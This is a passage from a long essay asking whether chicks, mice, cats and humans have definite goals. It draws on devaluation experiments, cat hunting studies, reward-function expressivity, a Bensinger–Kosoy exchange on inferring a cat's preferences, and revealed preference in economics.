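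Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 2011 with preschool children, who performed simple actions to see video clips. Some children could choose between two actions, while others had only one available at a time, and both groups performed each action equally often. After the children had watched one clip until they were tired of it, those who had been able to choose preferred the action that produced the other clip, while the rest chose both actions equally. Repetition alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an action still has a goal.

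### A cup that runs away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put hungry young chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. As the chick walked, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, so walking toward the cup left the chick farther from it and walking away brought the chick closer. For 20 others the cup moved half as far as the chick did.

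If the cup is a distance *d* away and the chick walks *x* towards it, the gap becomes

*d* − *x* + 2*x* = *d* + *x* when the cup moves twice as far, and

*d* − *x* + *x*/2 = *d* − *x*/2 when it moves half as far.

A chick in the second group only has to walk further than usual. A chick in the first group drives the cup away by approaching it, and can reach it only by walking in the opposite direction, which makes the cup catch up. In half of each group the cup moved alone, and in the other half everything the chick could see moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food. These are the percentages of successful trials:

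| What moved | Twice as far as the chick | Half as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 35 | 99 |
| All the visible surroundings | 22 | 94 |

Half of the chicks in the hardest condition never managed four successes in a row, even when they started 7.6 cm from the cup. The chicks for which only the cup moved improved at first, then got worse. They learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them, but then began turning round too early, which sent the cup away again. Afterwards, every group succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time in an ordinary runway.

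Hershberger thinks a chick intends a certain perception, the cup growing larger in its view, and that its legs move automatically to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. Reversing the feedback makes the same mechanism increase the difference. On this reading, the chick has a wanted outcome but no representation that links any particular movement to it, so it meets half of the definition. One could instead conclude that the chicks weren't walking in order to get food, because they had no representation of what walking did.

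One chick in the hardest condition did learn to get the food, failing on only 6 of its last 60 trials. It stood tall, faced the side wall and sidestepped until the glitter tape was in front of it, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too soon, it saw the cup and chased it away, as the other chicks did. The chick seemed to be using whatever movement brought food, but a habit of sidestepping could have produced the same behaviour, and Hershberger didn't devalue the food to test whether it was a habit. The chicks were only days old and had lived in small cages that were dark for 55 minutes of every hour. Their failure is good evidence that ordinary approach needn't involve knowing what walking does, but weaker evidence about an adult bird that has had the chance to learn.

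### Must an animal pass these tests?

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for whether an animal's behaviour is intentional, meaning that it comes from a belief and a desire. The behaviour should be sensitive to the outcome's value and to the act's effect. Rajcic and Søgaard read them as holding that only strict laboratory conditions can test this, and that an animal doesn't show an intention just by approaching food.

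Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who study animal minds, objected in 1995 that nobody can test the claim that an animal holds a particular belief in isolation. If a prediction fails, one can always keep the claim and change a background assumption instead, as with a scientific hypothesis. Hershberger's chicks, for example, may have wanted the food and firmly believed that walking towards things brings them closer. That belief had worked everywhere else, and a hundred trials may have been too few to change it. Allen and Bekoff preferred to study animals' intentions through evolution.

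Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied that they had never assumed that one experiment could settle the matter. They had stressed the practical value of their criteria more than their logical force. They thought the evolutionary approach had the more serious fault, because it insulated claims about animals' intentions from scientific evaluation.

Heyes and Dickinson have the stronger argument about evidence. An animal can keep a belief through a hundred failures, but the more such beliefs an explanation invokes, the less it predicts. An untested animal may still want things, though. If the definition is right, whether a wild crow has the two representations doesn't depend on whether anyone has tested it by making its food disgusting.

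Some philosophers have a stricter standard. Donald Davidson, for example, argued that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and that only a creature that can interpret language has that concept. By his standard, a rat that passed both tests would still have no beliefs, and so no goals in the sense defined here. Most research on rats uses a less demanding notion of representation.

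### Goals that combine

Two recent accounts try to say more about what sort of representation a goal is. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) emphasise that goals control rational behaviour and that they combine with one another and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can combine these into the goal of running it uninjured, and will lengthen her practice runs more gradually. If she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch. Abel and Ho don't claim that these two properties are enough to define a goal.

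Behaviour doesn't combine the way goals do. Suppose a rat's best route to a big piece of cheese bends one way when it also wants a small blue piece, and the other way when it instead also wants a small pink piece. Averaging the two routes could take the rat straight to the big piece and past both small ones, whereas combining the goals first gives a route that collects all three. If a rat that had experienced only the two separate situations took this route the first time it could, that would be a reason to think it had stored goals and not just routes.

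Abel and Ho compare a goal to a sentence, which has both a form and a meaning. In reinforcement learning, the form is a reward function, and the meaning is the preferences between policies that its rewards jointly produce. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Some forms cannot express every meaning. For example, a "Markov" reward function depends only on the agent's current experience, not on what happened earlier. It expresses a division of policies into good and bad if every good policy earns more reward than every bad one. Abel and other colleagues proved in 2021 that in some environments there is a division that no Markov reward function can express.

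A small example shows how this can happen. A rat runs round a track with two junctions, and at each one it can turn left (L) or right (R) before running on to the other. Its goal is to turn the same way at both. Let *A*(*x*) be the total discounted reward it gets at the first junction by always turning *x* there, and *B*(*y*) the total at the second by always turning *y*. The value of a policy is *V*(*x*, *y*) = *A*(*x*) + *B*(*y*), so

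*V*(L, L) + *V*(R, R) = *A*(L) + *B*(L) + *A*(R) + *B*(R) = *V*(L, R) + *V*(R, L).

The two good policies have the same total value as the two bad ones, so they can't both be worth more than each of the bad ones. A reward that also depended on the previous turn would solve the problem by giving 1 point for each turn that matched the one before it.

The theorem shows a limit on one way of writing down goals, and the rat could still have this goal. But the theorem counts against equating an agent's goal with its reward function, as people who work on reinforcement learning often do.

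### Goals as pictures of how things should be

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that utility functions are the right form for goals. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he suggests that a goal is the same kind of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea inchoate, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is.

Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow". Because they have to cover every possible state of the world, they usually depend on simple features such as how much of each good someone consumes. By contrast, he describes goal-models as "local but deep". An architect who wants to build a great cathedral may have a rich sense of how its parts should fit together, but no idea how many points to take off for a shorter nave, or what chance of one cathedral she would trade for a given chance of another.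 She keeps making whatever changes seem to bring the building closer to her ideal. Ngo compares this to a rocket that keeps checking whether it is on course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss on each side. Hershberger's chick, steering by the size of the cup in its view, would be a simple case of this.

Steering works best near the goal. A schoolchild who wants to run a large company can't steer towards it yet, and first has to choose between plans. Ngo thinks even these choices may come from steering, because people pick plans that preserve their picture of themselves as good, successful or loved.

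If Ngo is right about the architect, the architect may violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition, because for some pairs of lotteries over cathedrals she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. She would then have a definite goal but no utility function. That would support realism about single goals but count against the view that agents have a complete list of weighted goals. But Ngo offers no experiment, and an architect who has never thought about shorter naves might still have a preference about them when the money runs out.

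### Cells that track progress

Brain recordings are a more direct way to look for these representations. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained 13 mice to collect water from four places in a three-by-three maze, always in the same order. After the fourth reward, the first became available again. Each new task put the rewards in different places but kept the loop of four, and most of the mice did 40 tasks.

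On the first trial of a new task, after finding the fourth reward, experienced mice took the shortest path back to the first more often than chance would predict. They had never made that journey in the new task, so they couldn't be repeating a route that had worked there. They seem to have combined what they knew about loops with the new reward locations, which is the kind of combination Abel and Ho have in mind.

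El-Gaby and colleagues recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven of the mice. Of these neurons, 74 per cent were tuned to how far the mouse had got towards its next reward. Some fired early in the journey, some halfway and some just before the end, and the pattern stretched or shrank with the distance. This tuning stayed much the same wherever the rewards were, and speed and elapsed time didn't explain it.

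Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly, because representing its progress through a task is enough. This is plausible for the progress cells, since a cell that fires halfway to any reward doesn't indicate which reward. But El-Gaby and colleagues also found cells that fired at a fixed point in the loop after a particular step, such as getting water in a particular corner. These cells' activity helped predict whether the mouse would return to that step, often many seconds later, even after the researchers controlled for its choices on the previous ten trials. Yuan, Cazala and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive goal coding by dentate gyrus somatostatin-expressing interneurons in male mice*, likewise recorded cells in the hippocampus that became active before trained mice reached the places where they got rewards.

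The mouse's brain seems to carry information about where the mouse is going. But the definition also requires that the mouse represent the outcome as wanted, and that this representation help cause the act. We can know that a cell's activity predicts a trip to the corner without knowing whether the mouse would still go there if the water had made it ill.

### What exactly does the rat want?

Even if we accept the definition and have good evidence that a rat has both representations, we still have to say what outcome the rat wants, which is the granularity problem again. Devaluation can help. Robert Rescorla trained thirsty rats to make several responses that earned drinks with different, fairly unimportant flavours. When he made one flavour unpleasant, the rats made fewer of the responses that had earned it, so they must have represented more than "something to drink". But other descriptions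 would still fit, as with the mouse and the cheddar.

An agent's representation of its goal may not settle what the agent wants. In a comment, Wei Dai imagines giving Alexander's robot a model of the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. The robot predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and it gives negative utility to blue cells. This robot meets the definition, but the real world isn't a grid of coloured cells, so Dai asks what it "actually wants". One person replied that it wants whatever would minimise blue cells according to its present model, and that this probably isn't a coherent preference about the real world. Another thought it wanted not to see blue, in which case it might do best to burn out its own camera.

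Rajcic and Søgaard give a similar example of a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They say its goal can still be cheese, because a goal depends partly on the surroundings. A defender of the definition could say the goal is something yellow, since that is what the mouse represents. To settle this, we need to know what makes a representation stand for one thing and not another, and Millikan and Neander disagreed about that in the case of the frog. The cognitive-process definition therefore turns the dispute about what the frog is after into a dispute about what a state in its brain means.

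### Means and overlapping goals

A rat that wants a pellet and knows that pressing a lever delivers one also wants the lever to go down. It represents "lever down" as wanted and moving its paw as the way to bring that about, so "lever down" meets the definition of a goal. We could exclude means by counting only what the rat wants for its own sake. Devaluation then helps identify means, because if the rat stops wanting the lever down once the pellets disgust it, it wanted the lever down only as a means to the pellets.

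If the rat keeps pressing, however, it may have formed a habit, or it may have come to enjoy pressing for its own sake. In the second case, the act still has a goal, but the experimenter has not devalued it. The usual test for habit therefore assumes that the experimenter already knows which outcome the rat was working for.

Means can also turn into goals that interfere with the original one. In an example from Abel and Ho, a runner who wants to finish the marathon in under four hours tries to beat her previous day's time. If she gets 5 points for running five minutes faster than the day before and loses none for running five minutes slower, her best plan is to alternate slow and fast days forever. If she loses 5 points for running five minutes slower, alternating earns her nothing overall, and her best plan again depends only on the marathon goal. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999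 that extra rewards may change which behaviour is best unless they balance in this way.

Counting goals is no easier. Abel and Ho regard "eat out less" and "cook at home more" as two forms of roughly the same goal, and note that the second is easier to plan with because thinking of one dish is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Someone with both in mind has two goals if we count forms, but about one if we count meanings, though the count of one holds only while both lead her to prefer the same policies. If a friend invites her home for dinner every Friday, accepting can help her eat out less without making her cook more. The goals of El-Gaby's mice are just as hard to count, because the mice had four if each location is a goal and one if water is.

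### Partly planned, partly habit

The experiments separate acts with goals from acts without them, but much of what animals do seems to combine the two. *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) describes animals as choosing at a high level in pursuit of goals, then carrying out those choices through sequences they have already learned. This spares them from deliberating about every step but makes their behaviour somewhat less flexible.

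Such a mixture can give different results depending on what the experimenter measures. Researchers trained rats on a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days and then devalued the reward. On an overall measure of performance, both groups still acted in a goal-directed way. But devaluation affected the two groups differently in how long they took to start the sequence and to finish it.

A driver who sets out for the shops and absent-mindedly takes the turning to her office is in the same position as these rats. She got into the car because she wanted groceries and believed she could get them by driving to the shops, so the trip had a goal. But no such desire or belief caused the wrong turn. Whether she was acting for a goal as she turned the wheel depends on whether we count the turn as a separate act or as part of the trip, and the definition has no rule for dividing behaviour into acts.

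## What are a cat's goals?

A hungry cat is eating from its dish when a mouse runs across the kitchen floor. The cat leaves its food, kills the mouse, carries it back to the dish and finishes its meal without eating the mouse. Like the driver's trip to the shops, this could count as one act or several, and each way of dividing it suggests a different account of the cat's goals. Experiments on cats can rule out some of these accounts. They also give an idea of how much work it would take to list everything a cat wants.

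### Why leave a full dish?

The psychologist Robert Adamec staged almost exactly this scene in a 1976 experiment, whose abstract appears in Pets as Pests' *cats prefer killing thant eating* (2013). Six cats went without food for 48 hours. Adamec then offered them six foods, two at a time, and noted which they ate more of in an hour. The foods were beef, fish and chicken cat food, salmon, and freshly killed rats, either warm or cooled. On separate days, he gave each hungry cat one of the foods, starting with those it liked least. He let the cat eat for 45 seconds and then brought in a live rat.

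The cats stopped eating, travelled four feet, leapt off a shelf and killed the rat. Then they carried it back to the dish and went on eating the food there. The only exception was once, when a cat stayed with its favourite food. The cats attacked just as quickly and in the same way whatever food was in the dish, and when there was no food at all.

The cats already had a meal, and most of them preferred it to rat, so it would be strange if they killed only to get a meal. WikiVet, an online veterinary encyclopaedia, adds that they showed almost no interest in eating the rats, and concludes that the motivation to hunt is separate from hunger. Adamec concluded more cautiously that hunger strengthens a tendency to hunt, which then takes precedence over eating. This fits WikiVet's observation that a hungry cat takes on larger prey and bites sooner, though a well-fed cat still hunts. Adamec's experiment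 can't show what well-fed cats do, because all six cats had fasted for two days.

A cat that wanted as much food as possible might also have left the dish. The food would still be there a minute later, but the rat might not, so the cat would lose almost nothing by killing first and eating afterwards. Adamec suggested that hunting takes precedence for roughly this reason, since prey is hard to catch in the wild and a cat that takes every chance to kill may end up with more to eat. An experimenter could test whether the cat was after food or the kill by taking the dish away whenever the cat left it. A cat after food should learn to stay, at least when it preferred the food in the dish to the rat, while a cat after the kill should keep leaving.

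Alternatively, the sight of a rat may set off a fixed pattern of stalking and biting, with no goal behind it. An overview from the National Academies distinguishes this quiet, predatory attack from defensive attack, which involves something like fear. In 1964, Warren Roberts and Harold Kiess took cats that didn't normally attack rats and made them attack by passing a current through electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. While the current was on, the cats learned to take the branch of a Y-shaped maze that led to a rat they could attack. A biting reflex wouldn't explain why they learned which way to turn. The cats would work for the chance to attack, although they seem to have wanted it only because of the current.

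What a cat eats does affect how much it hunts. In a study of 355 cats in 219 English households, published in 2021, Martina Cecchetti and colleagues found that cats switched to food with a high meat content brought home 36 per cent less prey. Cats whose owners played with them for five to ten minutes a day brought home 25 per cent less. The first result suggests that cats hunt partly to get something their usual food lacks, and the second suggests that chasing a toy can partly replace chasing a mouse. But the owners counted only what the cats brought home, so the cats may have killed other animals that nobody saw.

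### Escaping or saying hello?

Observers can also get a cat's goal wrong by deciding beforehand what it is trying to do. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and timed how long they took to work a catch and get out. *Cats in a puzzle box* (Guthrie and Horton, 1938) describes a later, filmed version of his experiment. The box had a transparent wall, and a cat could open the door and get food by pressing against an upright pole. Over many trials, each cat dropped most of its needless movements and settled into its own fixed way of pushing the pole.

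Edwin Guthrie and George Horton, who published a book about the experiment in 1946, explained why the cats pushed the pole without the natural assumption that they were trying to get out. They thought that an animal tends to repeat the last thing it did in a situation. Pushing the pole was always the last thing a cat did in the box, because the door then opened. By the fifteenth trial in the film, one small tabby rubs against the pole fairly reliably, but Cinema Cats' *Cats in a Puzzle Box (1946)* says it is unclear whether the cat knows that this opens the door.

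Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard noticed in 1979 that these movements looked like how cats greet people. A cat that can't reach a person will often rub its head or side against the nearest object instead, and Guthrie and Horton's cats could see the people watching them. Moore and Stuttard put cats in a box with a pole that didn't open anything. The cats rubbed against it when a person was in view and hardly ever when nobody was.

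This is good evidence that the rubbing was a greeting, because the cats kept rubbing when it had no effect on the door and stopped when there was nobody to greet. Rubbing the pole is therefore poor evidence that a cat in a puzzle box wants to leave, though it may still want to. The opening door may also have had some effect in the original experiment, since a greeting alone doesn't explain why the cats dropped other movements.

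A cat that rubs against someone's legs could be leaving a scent mark, greeting them or asking for dinner. Discover's *Meowvolutionary psychology* argues that the rubbing comes from an inborn habit of marking objects with scent from glands on the head, and adds that people may teach a cat that rubbing gets it fed. An owner could test whether the rubbing is a request for food by feeding the cat at fixed times, whatever it does, and seeing whether it rubs less.

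### Asking cats what they prefer

A more direct way to find out what cats want is to offer them several things at once. Kristyn Vitale Shreve, Lindsay Mehrkam and Monique Udell did this in 2017 with pet cats and cats from a shelter. They gave each cat three foods, three toys, three scents and three kinds of contact with a person, one category at a time, and measured how long it spent with each. Then they offered the cat its favourite from each category together. Half of the cats spent the most time with the person, and a little over a third spent the most time with the food. Few chose the toy or the scent. Individual cats differed greatly in their preferences.

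The experiment was a good way to find each cat's favourite, but it was not meant to produce a complete ranking. Twelve things make 66 pairs. Comparing the three things in each of four categories covers 12 pairs, and comparing the four winners covers 6 more. The experiment did not test the other 48, which include every pairing of a cat's second-favourite food with a toy. Time is also an imperfect measure of preference, because a cat may need only a few seconds to eat something it wants very much.

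Even a complete ranking wouldn't supply the weights that a utility function needs. To measure them, the experimenter would have to offer the cat gambles, as with the mouse and the cream. She would also have to repeat the procedure with the cat hungry, fed, tired and frightened, or decide that one of these states reveals its real preferences.

Preference experiments are more useful for testing a particular idea about what cats like. In 2021, for example, Mikel Delgado, Brandon Han and Melissa Bain tested the common claim that cats enjoy working for their food. They gave 17 indoor cats a choice between a food puzzle and an open tray, running ten half-hour trials with each cat in its own home. The cats ate more from the tray and more often went to it first.

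This counts against the explanation that Adamec's cats left their dishes because they liked earning a meal. But a plastic puzzle doesn't run away as prey does, and a cat might find hunting rewarding without enjoying effort in general. The charity Four Paws says that cats find hunting exciting and rewarding in itself, which is why a well-fed cat often kills an animal and leaves it. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us whether the reward is the chase, the catch or the kill.

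### One dead mouse, three definitions

If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, then when the cat in the kitchen left its dish, its goal was to kill the mouse. "It wants to kill the mouse" predicts that the cat will leave its food, follow the mouse round the table and stop once the mouse is dead. "It wants to finish its meal" predicts none of this, though it does predict that the cat will then go back to its food.

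Adamec's results allow a rough calculation with MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. Suppose that each of the six cats met a rat once while eating each of the six foods. That makes 36 choices and, with the one exception, 35 attacks. For a utility function that gives +1 for attacking and −1 for staying at the dish, the score per choice is

1 + (35/36) log₂ (35/36) + (1/36) log₂ (1/36) ≈ 0.82 bits.

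"Stay with the food" also scores 0.82 unless we make the score negative when the cat does worse than chance at a goal. With that change, attacking the rat is clearly the better candidate. But "get as much food as possible" may predict the same 35 attacks. We can't use the calculation to choose between that goal and killing until someone runs a test in which the cat loses food by leaving the dish.

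If the history of selection fixes the goal, the goal is more likely to be food. Cats that killed small animals ate them or fed them to their kittens, and so left more descendants. Killing a mouse and leaving it uneaten doesn't have the effect for which selection favoured killing, but it needn't mean the cat has malfunctioned. Killing whenever possible can provide more food over a lifetime even if some kills are wasted. This account doesn't settle how to describe the target, for the same reasons as with the frog and the pellet. It also explains little about wants a cat has acquired during its life, such as a liking for one particular toy, unless we count learning as a kind of selection.

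The cognitive-process definition requires the cat to represent the dead or captured mouse as wanted, and pouncing as a way to get it. There is fairly good evidence that cats can represent things they can't see. *What's inside your cat's head?* (Vitale Shreve and Udell, 2015) reports that cats readily search behind the obstacle where they saw an object disappear. They usually fail a harder test, in which an experimenter puts the object in a container, secretly removes it behind a screen and shows them the empty container. But in 1992 Dumas designed a version more like hunting, in which food on a transparent string moved to a new hiding place while the cat was walking towards it and couldn't see it. The 19 cats found the food in an average of 8.57 out of ten trials.

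Cats may also infer from a sound that something is there. Saho Takagi and colleagues shook a box in front of 30 cats in Japanese cat cafés and then turned it upside down. *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) reports that the cats seemed puzzled when the box rattled but nothing fell out, and when it was silent but something did. If cats do make this inference, a cat that hears scratching behind a skirting board may expect an animal there, which would help explain how it can wait at a hole with no mouse in view.

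But a cat's memory of where something went fades quickly. Vitale Shreve and Udell describe an experiment by Fiset and Doré in which cats watched an object disappear and had to wait before searching for it. Their success fell sharply over the first ten seconds and was only slightly above chance after a minute. Cats did much better on a different task, which involved matching pictures or picking the one that didn't match, and some still met the researchers' standard after ten minutes. So a cat that waits at a hole for half an hour probably isn't relying only on having seen the mouse go in. It could be using smells, sounds or its memory of earlier catches there.

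None of this shows that the cat in the kitchen represented the outcome of its pounce. Roberts and Kiess's maze experiment is the best evidence that cats can act to get at prey, but their cats were under electrical stimulation. A devaluation test with mouse meat could show whether food was part of what the cat wanted from hunting, but if the cat hunted as much as before, it might still be acting out of habit.

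The cat's movements across the floor can count as directed at the mouse under all three definitions. The definitions differ on whether eating the mouse was also a goal. The predictive definition includes eating only if that improves the predictions, the selection account includes it because of what happened to the cat's ancestors, and the cognitive definition requires evidence about this cat's brain. These answers can all be true if they answer different questions. But the facts about the hunt don't determine whether it is a reason to include food in a complete list of the cat's goals.

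### A list that depends on who writes it

Adamec's results can make a cat's preferences look consistent or contradictory, depending on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose a cat eats more salmon than dead rat when it has both, but later leaves its salmon for a live rat. If the outcomes are "salmon" and "rat", the cat prefers salmon to rat and rat to salmon, so it has no utility function. If we replace "rat" with two outcomes, "a dead rat to eat" and "a live rat to kill", the contradiction disappears.

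Splitting the outcome is sensible here, but doing so every time the cat seems inconsistent leads to the trivial utility function, which fits any behaviour. Never splitting outcomes would mean calling the cat irrational just for distinguishing between hunting and eating. An observer therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes matter before judging how coherent the cat is.

One could count two outcomes as different only if the cat treats them differently. This excludes differences that mean nothing to a cat, such as whether its salmon was discounted. But how a cat treats two outcomes can vary with the circumstances. Adamec listed warm and cooled rats as separate foods, and a cat might care about the difference after one missed meal but not after four. Someone still has to choose the circumstances in which the cat's reactions count. A cat might also react differently to two outcomes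 without wanting one more than the other.

The list also needs a rule for goals that appear only in special conditions. Roberts and Kiess's cats worked to reach a rat when current flowed through the hypothalamus and otherwise left rats alone. If "attack rats" was one of their goals, the list should presumably include everything an electrode could make a cat pursue. If it was not, we need a reason to exclude goals caused by electrical stimulation but include those caused by hunger, which also changes what a cat wants by changing its brain state. One could reasonably answer that hunger is normal for a cat, but someone with a different standard of normality would write a different list.

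Another problem is that a utility function has to rank every outcome, including ones the cat has never encountered. Experiments could settle many of these rankings. For example, if a cat has never tasted duck, its owner can offer it duck and chicken to see which it prefers. But the cat may have no preference between them until it first tastes duck. The preference it then forms may depend on how and when the owner introduces the duck, for example on whether the cat is ill that day.

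There are other outcomes that a cat can't represent. Suppose a cat can go through one of two doors. Going through the left door gets it a treat but commits its owner to moving house in ten years' time, which will leave the cat's kittens without a home. Going through the right door leads to no treat and no move. The cat goes left, choosing a treat over no treat. If we read its behaviour as a choice between the full outcomes, it would imply that the cat values one treat above a home for its kittens, but we have no evidence of how it ranks outcomes it can't represent.

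Calling the cat indifferent to the move doesn't help, because indifference is itself a ranking. It would imply that any treat, however small, should outweigh the move, even for someone choosing on the cat's behalf. The utility function could instead leave out such outcomes and cover only what a cat can distinguish and care about. That may be enough to predict the cat's behaviour, but the function would no longer rank everything that can happen to the cat. We could also ask what the cat would prefer if it understood the choice, but a cat that could understand it would be very different from the actual one.

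### What would utopia be for a cat?

Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, disagreed about this problem in 2022. They were commenting on Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, an essay about the dangers of advanced AI. Kosoy hoped an AI could infer what a person wants and then act on it. Bensinger thought this was much harder when the mind being interpreted is only partly coherent, and used a cat as his example.

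Bensinger accepted that a cat's brain contains "shards of planning and optimization", but argued that working out what utopia would be for a cat is far harder than finding and reading the parts of its brain that encode goals. We would have to decide whether to "uplift" the cat by making it more intelligent, or to extrapolate from its present wants in some other way. An uplifted cat might feel sorry for mice, while a cat left as it is might be happiest with an endless supply of them. We would also need a reason for the decision and a procedure for carrying it out.

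Kosoy replied that it makes sense to ask what something wants only to the extent that it is an agent. If it is only partly coherent, its preferences are only approximately defined, so the question has only an approximate answer. She thought this largely offsets the extra difficulty of inferring them. On her account, preferences become more sharply defined as an agent scores higher on *g*, her measure of intelligence.

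She was less confident about cats. She doubted that they are general enough intelligences for the process to make sense, because an AI would have to infer a cat's preferences and then satisfy them better than the cat could, and it is hard to say what counts as "better" when the preferences are blurred. For humans, she suggested giving the AI the person's preferences and a better version of the aid to thinking that, in her model, consciousness provides. She guessed that cats lack this kind of consciousness because it evolved along with language and social behaviour.

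Bensinger wasn't persuaded that a partly coherent mind leaves more room for error. The mind might contain several parts with conflicting goals, so that its values depend on an idealised negotiation between them. Or it might have preferences about its own preferences, which would lead it to become more coherent through a long series of changes. In either case, he thought, the answer is harder to find but just as exact. Kosoy replied that parts which bargain rationally may amount to a single agent with one utility function.

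Kosoy's argument works well for everyday decisions. An owner doesn't need a precise utility function to know whether the cat would like to come in out of the rain. But "approximately defined" can mean either that the answer lies within a narrow range or that there are several very different answers and no basis for choosing between them. Utopia for a cat seems to have several very different answers. A future for an uplifted cat that pities mice and a future of endless hunting are not two estimates of the same thing, and a compromise between them might suit neither cat.

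Descriptions of a cat's goals that nearly agree in ordinary life can also imply very different ideal lives. In most gardens, a cat that chases more mice also catches more, so "it wants to chase" and "it wants to catch" give almost the same ranking of its evenings. Someone with unlimited resources who wanted to give the cat an ideal life might build mice that always escape if they accepted the first description, or deliver mice that can't run if they accepted the second.

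They also disagreed about whether wanting requires acting. Bensinger imagined a mind that feels more or less pleasure but has no machinery for choosing between actions. Kosoy first called the idea incoherent, then allowed that such a creature might "want" something in the everyday human sense, but not in the more fundamental sense that interested her. Her view fits the definition of a goal as what behaviour is directed at. But a cat with an illness it can do nothing about may feel better or worse even though none of its behaviour is directed at a cure. An owner who takes it to the vet against its obvious wishes is acting on a judgement about what is good for the cat, and even a complete list of the cat's goals might not include that.

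### The treat or the string?

Narrower questions can have definite answers. If a cat chases a toy mouse on a string, its owner can ask whether it is after the mouse or the string. She can drag the string alone, then pull the mouse with a thread the cat can't see. If the cat chases only the mouse, it was after the mouse. If it chases both, she can try a leaf, and may learn that the cat will chase anything small that moves in the right way.

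A string-pulling experiment shows why a cat's goals can be hard to identify. The abstract of *Domestic cats do not show causal understanding in a string pulling task* (Discover) describes 15 cats that could pull a string to get a treat that was out of reach. All of them succeeded with a single string. With two parallel strings, only one of which had a treat attached, no cat consistently chose the right one. When the strings crossed, one cat consistently chose the wrong string and the others did no better than chance.

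The cats may have wanted the treat but not understood how the strings worked. Or they may have liked pulling strings, in which case they had no reason to choose the one with the treat. Vitale Shreve and Udell note that the researchers raised the second possibility. This is again the problem of separating goals from capabilities, but here an experimenter can test for a liking for strings. She can offer a single string with nothing on it and see whether the cat pulls it as often after learning that it never brings food. If so, she can feed the cat until it refuses treats and see whether it still pulls the string.

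The cat that kept choosing the wrong crossed string may have been trying to get the treat by a bad rule, pulling whichever end was directly in front of the food. When the strings are crossed, that end belongs to the wrong string. But the cat could also have made those choices by chance. Each cat had ten attempts, and a cat choosing at random picks the wrong string at least nine times with probability 11/1,024. Among 15 such cats, the chance that at least one would do so is about 15 per cent. If the cat was wrong all ten times, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent, which makes chance a poor explanation.

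These questions are answerable because each compares two goals that would lead the cat to act differently in a situation someone can arrange. Moore and Stuttard could find out whether a cat was rubbing the pole as a greeting by having people leave the room. Adamec's experiment doesn't settle whether the cats wanted a kill or more food, but an experimenter could make progress on that too by taking away the dish. The scepticism about full goal sets is no reason to doubt such results. It also doesn't show that all descriptions of a cat's goals are equally good, since "it wants to avoid mice" wrongly predicts what a cat does in an ordinary house.

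Scepticism about whether a cat has a definite goal is stronger when nothing the cat could experience would distinguish between the possible goals, or when distinguishing between them would require turning it into a different animal. We can test whether a cat prefers salmon or a live rat, and whether its preference changes when it is full. But we can't use the same kind of test to find out whether it would rather be a clever cat that has stopped hunting, because a cat that could understand the offer would no longer be the cat we were asking about.

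## Do humans have a definite set of goals?

If anything has a definite set of goals, an adult human should. She can say what she is trying to do with her life, and she can start a medical degree whose benefits are ten years away. She can also consider offers that would mean nothing to a cat. If she is offered a better-paid job in another city, she can picture her children at a new school, ask about the hours and give an answer. So even if cats don't have definite goals, people might.

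Stated intentions are unreliable, though, so the stronger evidence for definite goals comes from how well people's choices fit together.

### What a shopper reveals

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their choices alone, an approach economists call revealed preference. Guala explains in *Preferences* that the only restriction Samuelson needed was that someone who picks one batch of goods over another doesn't also pick the second over the first.

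Suppose that Ruth and Ben each spend €12 a week on fruit, and that the prices of apples and pears change places between one week and the next:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Ruth buys | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €1 | €2 | 8 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples, 5 pears |
| Week 2 | €2 | €1 | 2 apples, 8 pears | 5 apples, 2 pears |

Ruth's choices are consistent. In each week, the basket she bought in the other week would have cost €18, which was more than she could afford, so she never turned it down. But Ben could have bought his other basket for €9 each time. In week 1 he took the pears when he could have had the apples and €3 worth of extra fruit, and in week 2 he did the reverse. If he prefers more fruit to less, no utility function over baskets fits both purchases.

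The general condition also covers longer chains. Basket *x* is revealed preferred to basket *y* if the shopper bought *x* when she could afford *y*, or if a series of such purchases leads from *x* to *y*. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that, whenever this is so,

*p* · *y* ≤ *p* · *x*,

where *p* stands for the prices when she bought *y*. In other words, she never buys the worse basket when the better one is cheaper. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases meets this condition, there is a continuous, increasing utility function by which every purchase was the best that the shopper could afford.

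The utility function √*a* + √*b* fits Ruth's purchases, where *a* is the number of apples and *b* the number of pears. It gives her first basket a value of 4.24, and gives four of each fruit, which would also have cost €12, a value of only 4. But the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b* also fits her purchases, and it gives both baskets a value of 12. Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits consistent choices, but it doesn't determine which one is Ruth's. No such function fits Ben's choices, because they fail the test.

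### How consistent are people?

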